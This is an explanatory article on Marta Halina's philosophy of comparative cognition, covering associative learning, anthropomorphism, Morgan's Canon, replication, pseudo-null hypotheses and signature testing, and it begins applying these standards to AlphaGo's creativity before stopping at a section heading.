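# Marta Halina on methods in comparative cognition and their lessons for AI evaluation

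## Why is it hard to infer a mind from behaviour?

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species acquire, process, store and act on information. Most of its subjects cannot report what they think, so researchers have to infer what goes on inside an animal from what it does. Marta Halina's work centres on whether such inferences are sound, which is a question for philosophers of science as much as for psychologists.

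The University of Cambridge lists Halina as Professor of Philosophy of Science, on leave for 2026–27, with interests in the philosophy of psychology, cognitive science and biology. Her main works include *Not Null Enough* (2018, with William Bausman), *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* (2019, with Henry Shevlin), *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022) and the short book *Animal Minds* (2024). Her 2023 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, introduces the field and mostly surveys other people's positions.

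Halina illustrates the difficulty with western scrub jays, which hide food in many places and come back for it later. They remember what they hid and where, and they don't look for worms that have had time to rot, so they also keep track of when they hid them. Researchers call this capacity "episodic-like" memory because the jays' behaviour doesn't show whether they also relive hiding the food, as a person might relive yesterday's lunch.

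### Learning by association

The usual alternative to a rich explanation is associative learning, in which an animal forms links between stimuli, or between actions and their results. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has regularly accompanied another. A dog salivates at the taste of food without any training. If a bell sounds whenever food arrives, the dog eventually salivates at the bell alone, as in the studies of the Russian psychologist Ivan Pavlov. In operant conditioning, an animal's behaviour changes because of its consequences. Actions that bring rewards become more likely and other actions become less likely, a principle known as Edward Thorndike's law of effect. For example, a cat trying to get food out of a puzzle box tries many actions until one happens to open it. After some repetition, the cat opens the box straight away.

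Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), the British polymath who tried to put the study of animal minds on a scientific footing, had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina (2026) explains in *Morgan's Canon* that the dog first did this by accident and learned the trick later. An observer who didn't know this history could easily credit the dog with an idea of how latches work.

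Associative accounts are also easy to produce, because a critic can think up a past pattern of rewards that would have led to almost any result. Starzak and Gray (2021), whom Halina cites in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that this holds for every experimental outcome. If so, a good fit with the data is only weak evidence for either a causal reasoning hypothesis or an associative one.

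Associative and cognitive accounts may not compete. The philosopher Mike Dacey argued in 2016 that "association" is a very abstract placeholder that many different mental processes could fill, and that explaining a behaviour may take both association and something more complex. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, traces the division to how psychologists generate their hypotheses, and denies that it marks two fundamentally different kinds of process.

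### Seeing too much and seeing too little

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something non-human, and the term usually implies that the attribution is unjustified. People anthropomorphise readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a film of three flat shapes moving in various directions at various speeds. Almost everyone described the scene in human terms, with the shapes fighting or chasing one another. Later studies found that cues such as eyes also prompt people to see a mind.

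These experiments show that people attribute minds readily. They do not show that any particular attribution to an animal is false, because a chimpanzee, unlike a triangle, may well have a mind. Dacey's 2017 proposal takes this difference into account. He sees anthropomorphism as a quick rule of thumb that helps people anticipate what other agents will do but is liable to misfire when no agent is present. He would still allow human-like attributions, but he wants researchers to treat the tendency as an implicit bias and correct it with techniques that work on other implicit biases, such as thinking of counter-stereotypical cases. For instance, a researcher might imagine an insect, or another animal that people seldom humanise, behaving intelligently.

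In *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020), Andrews reviewed three textbooks and found a prohibition on anthropomorphism in each. One, by John Pearce, criticises Roger Fouts, who communicated with chimpanzees in sign language. Fouts wrote that when he looked into the eyes of a chimpanzee named Washoe, he knew that she was a child. Pearce replies that Washoe may have experiences like a child's, quite different ones, or none, and that gazing into her eyes will not show which.

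Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who has worked in several animal laboratories and field sites, thinks that the science would lose its subject matter if researchers really obeyed the prohibition. One chimpanzee puts a hand over his mouth to hide a fear grin from a competitor. Another goes only for food that a dominant animal cannot see. These behaviours have nothing in common as movements. Researchers need everyday psychological notions like hiding and seeing to put them in one category and then ask what a chimpanzee must understand to do such things.

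The primatologist Frans de Waal had similarly defended anthropomorphism in 1999 as a source of hypotheses. He argued that humans, as animals themselves, can use their own experience to guess what a crow or a dog is trying to do, provided they take account of what biologists know about the species and then test the guess. He thought an accusation of anthropomorphism means nothing until the accuser says what is wrong with the particular hypothesis. De Waal and Pearce could agree that looking into Washoe's eyes might suggest an idea about her but could not confirm it.

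De Waal also named the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", which means refusing animals human-like qualities that they do have. Andrews and Brian Huss call it "anthropectomy". It stems from anthropocentrism, the habit of treating humans as special. In 2013, Cameron Buckner described a compound form, "anthropofabulation", in which the researcher treats humans as the standard and also overestimates how clever humans are. As a result, the animal fails a test that most people would fail as well.

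Halina argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using a distinction from Brian Keeley, that whether a capacity is unique to humans is mostly a factual matter. Someone who believes that only humans can have souls will think it is always a mistake to attribute one to a dog. But whether other species have insight or episodic memory has to be investigated. They could have these capacities if the capacities come from evolution and development, but probably lack them if they depend on a culture handed down through language.

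There is no agreed measure of whether researchers more often wrongly attribute human traits to animals or wrongly deny them. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that a research community gains most when principles with opposite biases compete, so individual scientists may as well follow their hunches. Andrews has also given up on eliminating bias, and would rather have researchers admit their biases and collaborate with those who have the opposite ones. Both proposals depend on the two sides responding to each other's arguments.

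### Killjoys and Morgan's Canon

The best-known sceptical argument is in a 2010 paper by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth on "killjoy" explanations, which explain clever-looking behaviour using only simple processes. She considered three abilities that researchers had claimed to find in animals such as crows and chimpanzees: insight, theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others) and mental time travel. Crows that seem to solve a problem by insight may be using actions from their natural repertoire or following cues in front of them. Chimpanzees that seem to read minds may be relying on innate and learned rules about what to expect in social situations.

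Shettleworth pointed out that research on people also keeps finding simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes where one would have expected reasoning. If humans too rely on cues and habits for much of what they do, a killjoy explanation of a crow's behaviour does not make the crow any less like us. Buckner thinks the field is unfair to animals and Shettleworth thinks it is too generous to them, but they agree that it compares animals with a flattering picture of humans.

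Morgan's Canon, which Morgan set out in 1894, is the traditional authority for preferring the killjoy explanation when both explanations fit. It is the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Most people now read it as a rule of parsimony, which favours the simpler explanation. Philosophers have objected to it on several grounds, which Halina reviews in both of her encyclopedia entries.

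"Higher" is vague. Different writers have used it to separate concepts from sensation, conscious thought from reflex, and reasoning from association, and each of these contrasts has problems. Simplicity is also unclear. One can measure it by counting the mental processes in an animal or the evolutionary changes needed to produce them, and the two counts can favour different explanations. For example, humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so if humans reason about causes, the hypothesis that chimpanzees do too may require fewer evolutionary changes, even though it gives the chimpanzee one more mental process than association alone.

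Elliott Sober's deeper objection is that parsimony makes a hypothesis more plausible only against the background assumptions of a particular inquiry, so a reason to favour simplicity in one study may not apply in the next. A rule favouring simplicity throughout animal psychology would need a justification that nobody has supplied. One candidate is that associative learning is so widespread among species that it is always a likely explanation. Irina Mikhalevich replied in 2014 that this may be circular, because if researchers credit associative learning whenever the evidence is ambiguous, it will look widespread partly for that reason.

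Morgan himself may not have held the view under attack. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds* (2017), he wanted the explanation that best fits the observations together with everything else one knows, and he believed that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones and so occur in fewer species. On this reading, the Canon rests on a claim about how common various faculties are, which biologists can check. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the general opinion among philosophers that Morgan's reasoning was fatally flawed, although Sober has done much to undermine the parsimony version.

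Andrews would drop the Canon in favour of ordinary scientific method. Halina grants that the rule may lack a justification as a universal principle, but suggests that it can still be useful case by case. When researchers already know that a species learns by association, as they do for honeybees and cuttlefish, that evidence gives them reason to rule out associative learning before inferring something like metacognition.

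Halina, Konstantinos Voudouris, Benjamin Farrar and Lucy Cheke also asked more than 200 comparative psychologists what they take the Canon to mean. The respondents did not appear to think it separates associative from cognitive processes, although much of the philosophical criticism assumes that they do. *Morgan’s ghosts* (2025), an editorial published alongside the survey, interprets the answers as a sign that researchers still value the Canon but apply it less dogmatically than they once did. The survey records only what scientists say about their methods, and Halina calls for more research on how the Canon works in daily practice.

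### When the evidence does not settle it

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence does not settle which hypothesis to believe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halina distinguishes two kinds. Research on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which David Premack and Guy Woodruff started in 1978, includes examples of both.

In contrastive underdetermination, two hypotheses fit the data equally well. For example, a chimpanzee that avoids food a dominant rival can see may understand that the rival sees it, or may follow a rule about where rivals go when their eyes point at something. Philosophers call the second explanation the behaviour-reading hypothesis. In 2006 Michael Tomasello and Josep Call conceded that both hypotheses fit the available experiments. They preferred the first, theory of mind, because it explained all the results at once, whereas behaviour reading required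 a new rule for each experiment. That is a reasonable ground for preferring one theory over the other, but it doesn't add to the evidence for it.

Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, because every experiment tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as that the animals were motivated and that the apparatus made sense to them. The failure shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees did poorly on tests of what others can see. Brian Hare and colleagues, who got a positive result in 2000, attributed the failures to the cooperative nature of the tasks and argued that chimpanzees may show their best social thinking only when they compete for food. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues objected in 2004 that the animals in one of the 1996 studies had needed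 hundreds of training trials, and instead studied the begging that apes do anyway when food is out of reach. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had repeated Hare's experiment in 2002 and did not get the positive result. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues attributed this to the 1.25-metre gap between the two pieces of food, widened it to 2 metres, and reported success in 2007.

Each of these replies is reasonable on its own. Together they are a little uncomfortable, because a researcher who can always blame the design can never be shown to be wrong. They are more than excuses because the researchers who gave them ran new experiments, which could have gone against them. Most researchers now accept that chimpanzees use information about what others see, although that wording leaves open whether chimpanzees are only reading behaviour.

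The same episode led Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, to ask what a replication is. She adopts the philosopher Edouard Machery's account, on which one experiment replicates another if it is the same type of experiment and takes a new sample of some component to check the original's reliability. That component can be the treatment, the measurement or the setting, as well as the animals. Researchers in this area draw conclusions about chimpanzees and seeing in general, so they are in effect treating their particular barrier or begging gesture as one sample from a larger class. Tests with transparent and opaque tunnels, with open and closed eyes, and with a mirror therefore all count as replications. On this account, replications are common in the field and many succeed.

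Halina disagrees with Machery about failed replications. When a replication changes many components at once and fails, any of the changes could be responsible, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the original was reliable. A failure is more informative when only the animals have changed. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tried to replicate an experiment with food placed on top of a tyre and inside it, but could not get the published procedure to work. They wrote to the original study's senior author, who had run into similar trouble and solved it with a change that the paper did not mention. They could find the problem because they had changed so little else.

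She thinks the looser failures have some value, since researchers use them to improve their designs and their understanding of the phenomenon. But she is cautious about the successes, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. In a 2021 survey of 210 researchers in the field, the median respondent expected 80% of their studies to be published, and 29 gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing. Reliable results also don't prove that the interpretation is right. If chimpanzees are only following a rule about line of gaze, the experiments will still come out positive every time.

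Alexandria Boyle (2021) is more doubtful still, arguing in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition* that even a close copy of an experiment is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which differences matter. If a capacity developed only in apes raised among humans, two groups of chimpanzees with different upbringings would be different populations, and the second experiment would not be a replication. A positive result in the second group is also hard to interpret, because someone who holds this theory of how the capacity develops can treat it as a different effect that merely looks similar.

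Boyle compares this with a case from learning theory. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it. Maes and colleagues failed fifteen times to reproduce the effect and still wrote that they had no doubt that it exists. Boyle finds this scientifically respectable because well-established theory supported the effect. Comparative cognition seldom has such theory. She concludes that its experiments, including replications, mostly help researchers adjust several theories at once and seldom show which one is right.

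Halina and Boyle have similar views. Halina says that a replication which changes one thing gives a clearer signal, but Boyle would ask how anyone can be sure that only one thing changed. Her question matters most when little is known about how a capacity develops, as is the case for most of the disputed capacities. More constraints on the hypotheses would help, and signature testing is one attempt to supply them. It looks at an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes.

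### What a mistake costs

Sometimes people have to make a decision before the evidence is conclusive. In December 2013, a group of lawyers, scientists and policy experts asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a dark shed. They argued, in part, that solitary confinement harms chimpanzees because of what their minds are like. A court that waits for certainty in such a case is also making a choice, and the animal suffers if that choice is wrong.

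A higher standard of proof reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halina gives the example of a medical treatment, where the standard should be low if missing a real effect means that patients die untreated and mistakenly finding one means that they take something cheap and harmless. The philosopher Jonathan Birch applied this reasoning to animal welfare in 2018. Under his rule, a welfare scientist should accept, for the purposes of a given policy, that a species has some mental state if and only if affirming it has a better expected welfare outcome than not affirming it.

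In a simple version of Birch's rule, let p be the probability that the animals have the state, B the welfare gained by protecting them if they have it, and C the welfare lost by protecting them if they do not. Affirming the hypothesis is worth it when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(B + C). If B is nine times C, a probability just above 10% is enough, so one can affirm the hypothesis without believing that the animals probably have the state. The rule covers what to accept in a policy context, and a scientist could apply it while remaining doubtful in the laboratory.

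Turning this into a usable standard is the hard part. For sentience, Birch proposed in 2017 that one credible indicator in at least one species should be enough to cover that species' whole order. Michael Woodruff thought this too weak and asked for many more independent indicators, to reduce the uncertainty about the principle's scientific support. Rachael Brown thought it too strong in some cases, because it would exclude a species with several weak lines of evidence for sentience but no single indicator at a statistically significant level.

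Halina does not say which of the three is right. She reports general agreement that welfare consequences should affect the standard of evidence where research has clear policy implications, and that the right standard varies from case to case. Woodruff and Brown both think more than one line of evidence should count, but they disagree about whether several weak signs can substitute for a strong one. Weighing the consequences cannot settle this disagreement, because the calculation needs a value for p as an input.

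## Should the simpler explanation be accepted until it is disproved?

Many researchers accept an associative explanation of an animal's behaviour, or some other modest one, until an experiment rules it out. Researchers seldom try to estimate how probable it is that the animal has a given mental capacity. They call the favoured explanation the "null hypothesis", a term from statistics. Bausman and Halina (2018) argue in *Not Null Enough* that the statistical reasoning behind the term does not apply to this practice.

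### Why a statistical null gets the benefit of the doubt

In a 2006 experiment, Alicia Melis and colleagues let chimpanzees steal food from a competitor by reaching through either an opaque tunnel or a transparent one, to see whether the type of tunnel made a difference. Extraneous variables, such as hunger, also affect what a chimpanzee does, and experimenters either hold them constant or spread them at random across the conditions. Even when they are spread at random, more of a chimpanzee's hungry days could fall in one condition by chance and produce a difference that has nothing to do with the tunnels. The statistical null hypothesis is that the difference seen in an experiment is due to extraneous variables alone.

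Researchers can estimate how much these variables matter. The tunnel is the same on every opaque-tunnel trial, so any variation among those trials must come from something else. A common test divides the difference between the conditions by a measure of this noise:

t = (mean of condition 1 − mean of condition 2) / standard error

The standard error grows with the variation within each condition and shrinks as the number of observations rises. Researchers use t to work out how often noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they reject the null hypothesis.

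Researchers testing a null hypothesis usually allow a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true but about a 20% chance, and sometimes 30% or 40%, of retaining it if it is false. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this form of testing, thought the balance should depend on the consequences of each error. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later described the imbalance as a form of Occam's razor, a bias towards the simpler hypothesis that there is no effect. Bausman and Halina think the null is favoured instead because it stands for causes that the researchers already know about, have tried to control and have measured.

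The benefit is not very large either. An experiment with a 20% rate of false retention has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and in the behavioural sciences the chance is often far lower. A non-significant result may come from too few animals or a poor measurement, so researchers usually treat it as a lack of evidence for the alternative. For example, physicists announced the Higgs boson because background processes alone had only a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing the decay patterns they saw, but they would not have announced a finding in favour of background processes if the patterns had looked ordinary.

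### Behaviour reading as a pseudo-null

The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli wrote in 2007 that anyone who wants experimental evidence of theory of mind in animals "must first falsify the null hypothesis". Their null hypothesis was the behaviour-reading hypothesis, which says that animals predict what others will do using only rules about observable behaviour. Penn and Povinelli thought no experiment had falsified it, and concluded that chimpanzees, corvids and all other non-human animals reason only about what they can observe.

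Bausman and Halina call this kind of hypothesis a pseudo-null. It is a causal explanation that researchers label a "null" and accept until someone disproves it, without the statistical setting that would justify doing so. In the tunnel experiment, the statistical null was that the result was due to chance, and the researchers had rejected it before they reported a positive result. Behaviour reading is a rival explanation of what in the chimpanzee's mind caused that result. It does not predict how the data will be distributed, so it has no test statistic. Even a real null would not support Penn and Povinelli's conclusion, because failing to reject a null is not evidence that it is true. Bausman and Halina find the same strategy in ecology, where Stephen Hubbell defends his neutral theory as a null. The theory explains how common each species is without appealing to differences between species.

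A defender could answer that everyone agrees behaviour reading happens, just as everyone agrees that noise does. Animals do learn that certain cues go with certain actions. But the hypothesis also requires chimpanzees to have exactly the rules they would need to pass each experiment, and whether they have those rules is in dispute.

### Fitting the rules to the results

In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Halina (2015) had already used Penn and Povinelli's own definition of mindreading to defend the experiments. By that definition, an animal reads minds if it forms an internal variable (ms) that varies reliably with another animal's cognitive state (cs), so that ms = f(cs), and uses ms to infer changes in that state.

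Researchers test for this with two methods described by John Stuart Mill. In the method of difference, they change whether a competitor can see the food and keep everything else as constant as they can. But they cannot change what the competitor sees without also changing something observable, such as the position of a barrier. So they also use the method of agreement, testing many situations in which the competitor cannot see the food, because its head is turned, its eyes are closed or an opaque barrier is in the way. If chimpanzees treat all these situations alike, and the situations have nothing else in common, the chimpanzees are probably keeping track of whether the competitor can see the food.

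The sceptic replies that a chimpanzee could have a rule connecting each observable situation directly to the right response. Halina identifies this as a version of the theoretician's dilemma, an old puzzle about all theories that mention unobservable things. If a theory uses something unobservable to get from one set of observations to another, one can always remove it and connect the observations directly. Someone could remove electrons from physics in this way, but physicists claim evidence for electrons without first solving the puzzle. The comparison is imperfect because behaviour reading is another account of what is inside the chimpanzee, which an experiment might in principle test, whereas dropping electrons from physics offers no other account of what is inside the atom.

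In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, a paper for an online conference, Halina writes that nobody had run such an experiment. She borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Suppose a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more shows a runner at 50 kilograms before and after a marathon. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose five kilograms. They are also consistent with the runner not having lost half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for that claim, because the scale would have given the same readings if it were false.

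Halina thinks mindreading experiments are severe tests of mindreading because chimpanzees could have ignored what the competitor saw, as they seemed to in the 1990s. Sceptics took those failures as support for behaviour reading. When later experiments came out positive, the sceptics added rules that would produce the new results. Mayo compares this reasoning to that of a Texan who shoots at a board and then draws a target around the holes.

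The philosopher Robert Lurz objected that one of the behaviour-reading rules had been as open to disproof as mindreading. In Hare's 2000 experiment, subordinate chimpanzees preferred food that a barrier hid from a dominant animal. If they had shown no preference, this would have counted equally against the idea that they follow the dominant's line of gaze and the idea that they understand seeing. Halina replied by asking how sceptics choose their rules. If they take them from experiments that have already succeeded, no result can count against the sceptics' position, and a failure would refute one rule but leave the behaviour-reading hypothesis intact.

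Her argument is convincing against an open-ended list of rules but weaker against a single definite rule with independent support. Lurz can point to studies in which chimpanzees follow others' gaze and use it to find hidden food. He wants experiments in which seeing and line of gaze lead to different predictions, though he admits they are hard to design. Andrews doubted that any experiment could fully separate the two hypotheses, because a mindreader has to read behaviour too.

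Irina Mikhalevich objected that severe tests do not trouble someone who regards behaviour reading as the default, because a default does not need evidence. This objection leads to the 2018 paper. Halina agreed that her argument depended on denying that behaviour reading is the default.

### Does simplicity count as evidence?

Elliott Sober suggested to Bausman and Halina that model selection theory might justify the default. The best-known tool of this kind is the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing statistical models, which in its usual form is:

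AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, which a modeller can adjust to fit the data, such as the slope m and the intercept b in y = mx + b. L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better. Extra parameters help a model fit the data already collected, but they also make it more likely to fit the noise and predict new data badly. The criterion therefore links simplicity to predictive accuracy.

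Behaviour reading, however, is simple in a different sense, because it leaves out a cause, the representation of mental states. Bausman and Halina point out that a model with fewer causes need not have fewer parameters. Treating two causes as interacting rather than additive gives a model another parameter but no new cause. Hubbell's neutral model leaves out selection but has three parameters, one more than an older model that includes it.

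To use the criterion, researchers would first have to express behaviour reading and mindreading as mathematical models and count the parameters in each. Behaviour reading might well score worse if it needs a new rule for each experiment. The criterion also ranks only the models that someone has thought to compare, all of which may be poor, and the ranking does not show what mechanism produced the data.

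### The rook that solved four tubes

Associative learning looks like a safer default than behaviour reading, because many animals certainly learn by association. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina (2022) considers whether researchers must rule out associative learning before crediting an animal with causal reasoning. Her main example is a 2006 experiment on rooks by Amanda Seed and colleagues.

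The rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube without losing it in a trap. Each tube had one working trap and one decoy. In Tube A the food slid safely over the decoy. In Tube B it fell through the decoy's open bottom, and the bird could pick it up. Four rooks started with each tube. Seven of the eight learned to solve theirs, and all seven then solved the other one, so they had not just learned a cue specific to the first tube. But they could still have been following a rule that worked for both tubes, such as "avoid the hole with the black disc at the bottom".

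Seed and colleagues removed that cue in Tubes C and D. They turned the old decoys into working traps, and no single visible cue was enough to solve both tubes. One of the seven rooks, Guillem, solved both. The researchers tentatively suggested that Guillem understood the causal features of the task and that the other six probably did not.

Halina shows that a more powerful form of association could explain even Guillem. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study the evolution of learning, call it unlimited associative learning (UAL). An animal with UAL can link a practically limitless range of new, compound stimuli and actions, even when time separates them, and can build new associations on old ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that almost all vertebrates and some arthropods and cephalopods have it.

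Such an animal encounters many things that occur together, and most of these pairings are useless to it. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, the animal builds a model that predicts what it will sense next, learns when the predictions go wrong, and gives more weight to errors that come from reliable signals. Corvids spend much of their development handling objects. In their experience, solid things do not pass through one another and unsupported things fall, while the colour of a barrier predicts very little. A rook should therefore learn about solidity and support more easily than about black discs, and should be able to apply that learning to an unfamiliar tube.

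This explains why Guillem succeeded better than it explains why the other rooks failed. Halina admits that, on this account, the failures are more puzzling than the success, given how much experience the birds have with solid objects. She also proposed the explanation sixteen years after the experiment, fitting it to Guillem's success. By the standard she applied to behaviour reading, the rook results are no evidence for UAL. But she claims only that the experiment left open the possibility that Guillem used UAL.

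Halina thinks researchers should give up the null-hypothesis approach rather than design more tubes to rule UAL out. UAL and causal reasoning are both causal explanations of the same behaviour, and researchers should compare them by their evidence, scope, explanatory power and success in predicting new findings. More tubes might never decide between the two explanations, since a rook could in principle use UAL to learn almost any regularity it has met before.

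The two explanations may be compatible. Predictive models of the kind Ginsburg and Jablonka describe are also a well-known account of how agents learn the causal structure of the world, and Halina suggests that UAL could form part of a hybrid explanation. A bird that has learned that unsupported things fall, and uses this to solve a new tube task, is doing much of what psychologists mean by causal reasoning. Association seemed a safe default because it was modest, but a version strong enough to explain Guillem lacks that advantage.

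### Is association more likely to begin with?

Sober has a better argument for favouring association, based on shared ancestry. If two related species behave alike, and researchers know which mechanism produces the behaviour in one of them, this is evidence that the same mechanism produces it in the other. UAL seems to be widespread among vertebrates, so rooks probably have it, and there is no comparable evidence that they reason about causes. Halina accepts that this may justify preferring UAL to causal reasoning, but objects that there are probably many more than two candidate mechanisms.

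Suppose, for illustration, that UAL and causal reasoning predict Guillem's success equally well, and that ancestry makes UAL three times as likely as causal reasoning. If one of the two must be right, UAL has a probability of 75%. Adding a third explanation that is as likely as UAL lowers that probability to three in seven, or about 43%. UAL is then probably wrong, even though it is still three times as likely as causal reasoning. Seed and colleagues had suggested a third explanation of this sort. Guillem may have understood that solid objects cannot pass through one another without understanding gravity, and these two abilities seem to be separate in early childhood.

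Ancestry can make one explanation more likely than another, and new evidence can then change how likely each one is. Bausman and Halina don't object to such arguments. They only ask that people who rely on prior evidence present it as evidence and stop using the word "null".

In 2012, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes warned researchers not to overlook associative learning, because it occurs in many species and shapes a good deal of complex human behaviour. But she rejected the assumption that an associative explanation should be accepted whenever it fits the evidence. She argued that researchers have to work out both the associative explanation and its rival in enough detail that they make different predictions, and then test them. Halina takes a similar position.

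Heyes's own work on theory of mind provides an example of a useful sceptical hypothesis. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes (2014) blames some of the field's troubles on the difficulty of conceiving alternatives to "full-blown" mindreading. Her alternative, submentalizing, explains the results by general processes such as memory and attention. Halina thought it better than behaviour reading, because animals certainly have memory and attention, but objected that Heyes too was reinterpreting old results. Heyes later proposed a control that could provide evidence against it. Great apes had looked in anticipation towards the place where a person with a false belief would search, and she suggested repeating the experiment with inanimate objects in place of people. When Christopher Krupenye and colleagues did so in 2017, the apes no longer anticipated correctly, which counts against submentalizing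 as an explanation of the original result.

### Errors, limits and biases

Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos, Rachael Brown and Colin Allen use the term "not-A-then-B error" for ruling out association and then concluding that an animal thinks like a human. They connect the error with success testing, which judges a capacity by whether the subject passes a task. Many processes can lead to a pass, so a pass does little to narrow the possibilities. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, had already complained that success testing had produced "a great deal of debate, but little progress".

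Signature testing is a proposal to judge a capacity by the whole pattern of performance. For example, many animals, and people who have no time to count, find it easier to tell 8 dots from 16 than 14 from 16, and their accuracy depends on the ratio between the two numbers. Exact counting would not produce this pattern of errors, so the errors provide evidence about the mechanism that correct answers would not.

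In 2020, Bastos and Taylor applied the approach to kea, large parrots from New Zealand. The birds learned that they could exchange black tokens, but not orange ones, for food. An experimenter then took one token from each of two transparent jars, hid each in a closed hand, and let the bird choose a hand. Kea preferred the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens even when both jars held the same number of black tokens, so they were not just comparing quantities. When a barrier divided each jar, they considered only the tokens the experimenter could reach. They also favoured an experimenter who had shown a bias towards picking black tokens. Bastos and Taylor interpreted the three results together as signatures of a general ability to combine statistical information with physical and social information.

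A rule such as "choose the jar with more black tokens" would give the wrong prediction in some of these conditions, so the pattern of results is more informative than any single pass. But all three signatures are successes, and a critic could reasonably ask whether kea also make the mistakes we would expect from an animal with this ability.

Halina recommends combining signature testing with a wider range of hypotheses. A distinctive pattern of errors is of little use if researchers have only two explanations to compare it with, and adding more explanations doesn't help if they all predict that the subject will pass. Although sceptical, Penn and Povinelli had also written that the pattern of successes and failures was likely to provide the most interesting evidence.

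Signatures reduce underdetermination but do not remove it. Suppose a certain error has an 80% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 20% chance under its rival. Seeing the error multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by four, and seeing three independent errors of this kind multiplies them by 64. A pass that both hypotheses predict equally well leaves the odds unchanged. Although animals with the same mechanism should show similar patterns, similar patterns do not establish that the mechanism is the same. A critic can also devise a new rival afterwards that fits every error. Signature testing is therefore most convincing when researchers say in advance which errors they expect.

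In *Animal Minds*, Halina (2024) endorses signature testing but does not rely on behaviour alone. The book is about whether animals reason about things they cannot observe, such as forces and mental states, and she argues that research on this question should draw more on neuroscience and biology. Earlier, in the discussion of the conference paper, the researcher Corina Logan had suggested that brain activity might help to separate mindreading from behaviour reading, and Halina called work on the underlying mechanisms one of the most promising routes forward.

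Brain evidence could distinguish two processes that produce the same behaviour, including the same errors. But researchers would need to know how mindreading differs from behaviour reading in a human brain before they could look for that difference in a chimpanzee's. Logan suspected that much of what they believe about the human case is assumption.

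## How do AlphaGo and other artificial agents fare by the standards of animal research?

An artificial agent is in one way easier to study than a chimpanzee, because its engineers can explain how it works. The company DeepMind published the design of AlphaGo, its program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Halina (2021) asks in *Insightful artificial intelligence* whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that comparative psychologists apply to animals.

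Halina takes her definition of a creative product from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who requires it to be new, surprising and valuable. AlphaGo's play meets this definition. Go players have a proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", meaning the second line from the edge of the board, yet AlphaGo introduced a sequence of repeated moves there. Boden's definition covers only the moves, so Halina turns to research on insight to consider how the program arrives at them.

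### What counts as insight in a bird

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees that could not reach a hanging banana. They looked over the situation and then seemed to see the whole solution at once. Psychologists now use the term "insight" for cases where an animal or a person suddenly arrives at a whole solution without trial and error.

Halina identifies two capacities that animal researchers regularly treat as critical. Mental scenario building is the ability to run through actions in one's head before trying them. Domain-general understanding is knowledge of properties such as weight, rigidity and connection that an animal can apply to any kind of object or situation. This understanding helps to overcome "functional fixedness", the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic 1945 experiment, people had to attach a lit candle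 to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few thought of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf.

Bernd Heinrich tested ravens in 1995 with food that hung from a perch on a long string. To get the food, a bird had to repeatedly pull up a length of string, stand on it and reach down for more. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly performed the whole sequence and repeated it without error until it had the food. Researchers who call this insight mean that the bird simulated the steps beforehand, consciously or not. But Alex Taylor and colleagues argued in 2012 that New Caledonian crows can solve problems spontaneously without planning their actions. Each pull brings the food visibly closer, and that might be enough to keep a bird pulling.

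To exclude other explanations, researchers choose problems the animal is unlikely to have met, check that the solution is not part of its natural behaviour, and vary the task to find out what it understands. The case of Betty, a New Caledonian crow at the University of Oxford, shows how difficult it can be to check for natural behaviour. In 2002 she could use either a straight wire or a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food. She had never handled wire before. Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers, thought she might understand hooks to a degree unknown outside our own species.

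Betty's later behaviour fitted this less well, because she sometimes bent a wire and then tried to use the unbent end. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools as part of their natural behaviour, and Rutz remarked that Betty might have been "a little robot" following a routine. Halina leaves open whether the crows have a fixed routine or something more flexible.

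### How AlphaGo chooses a move

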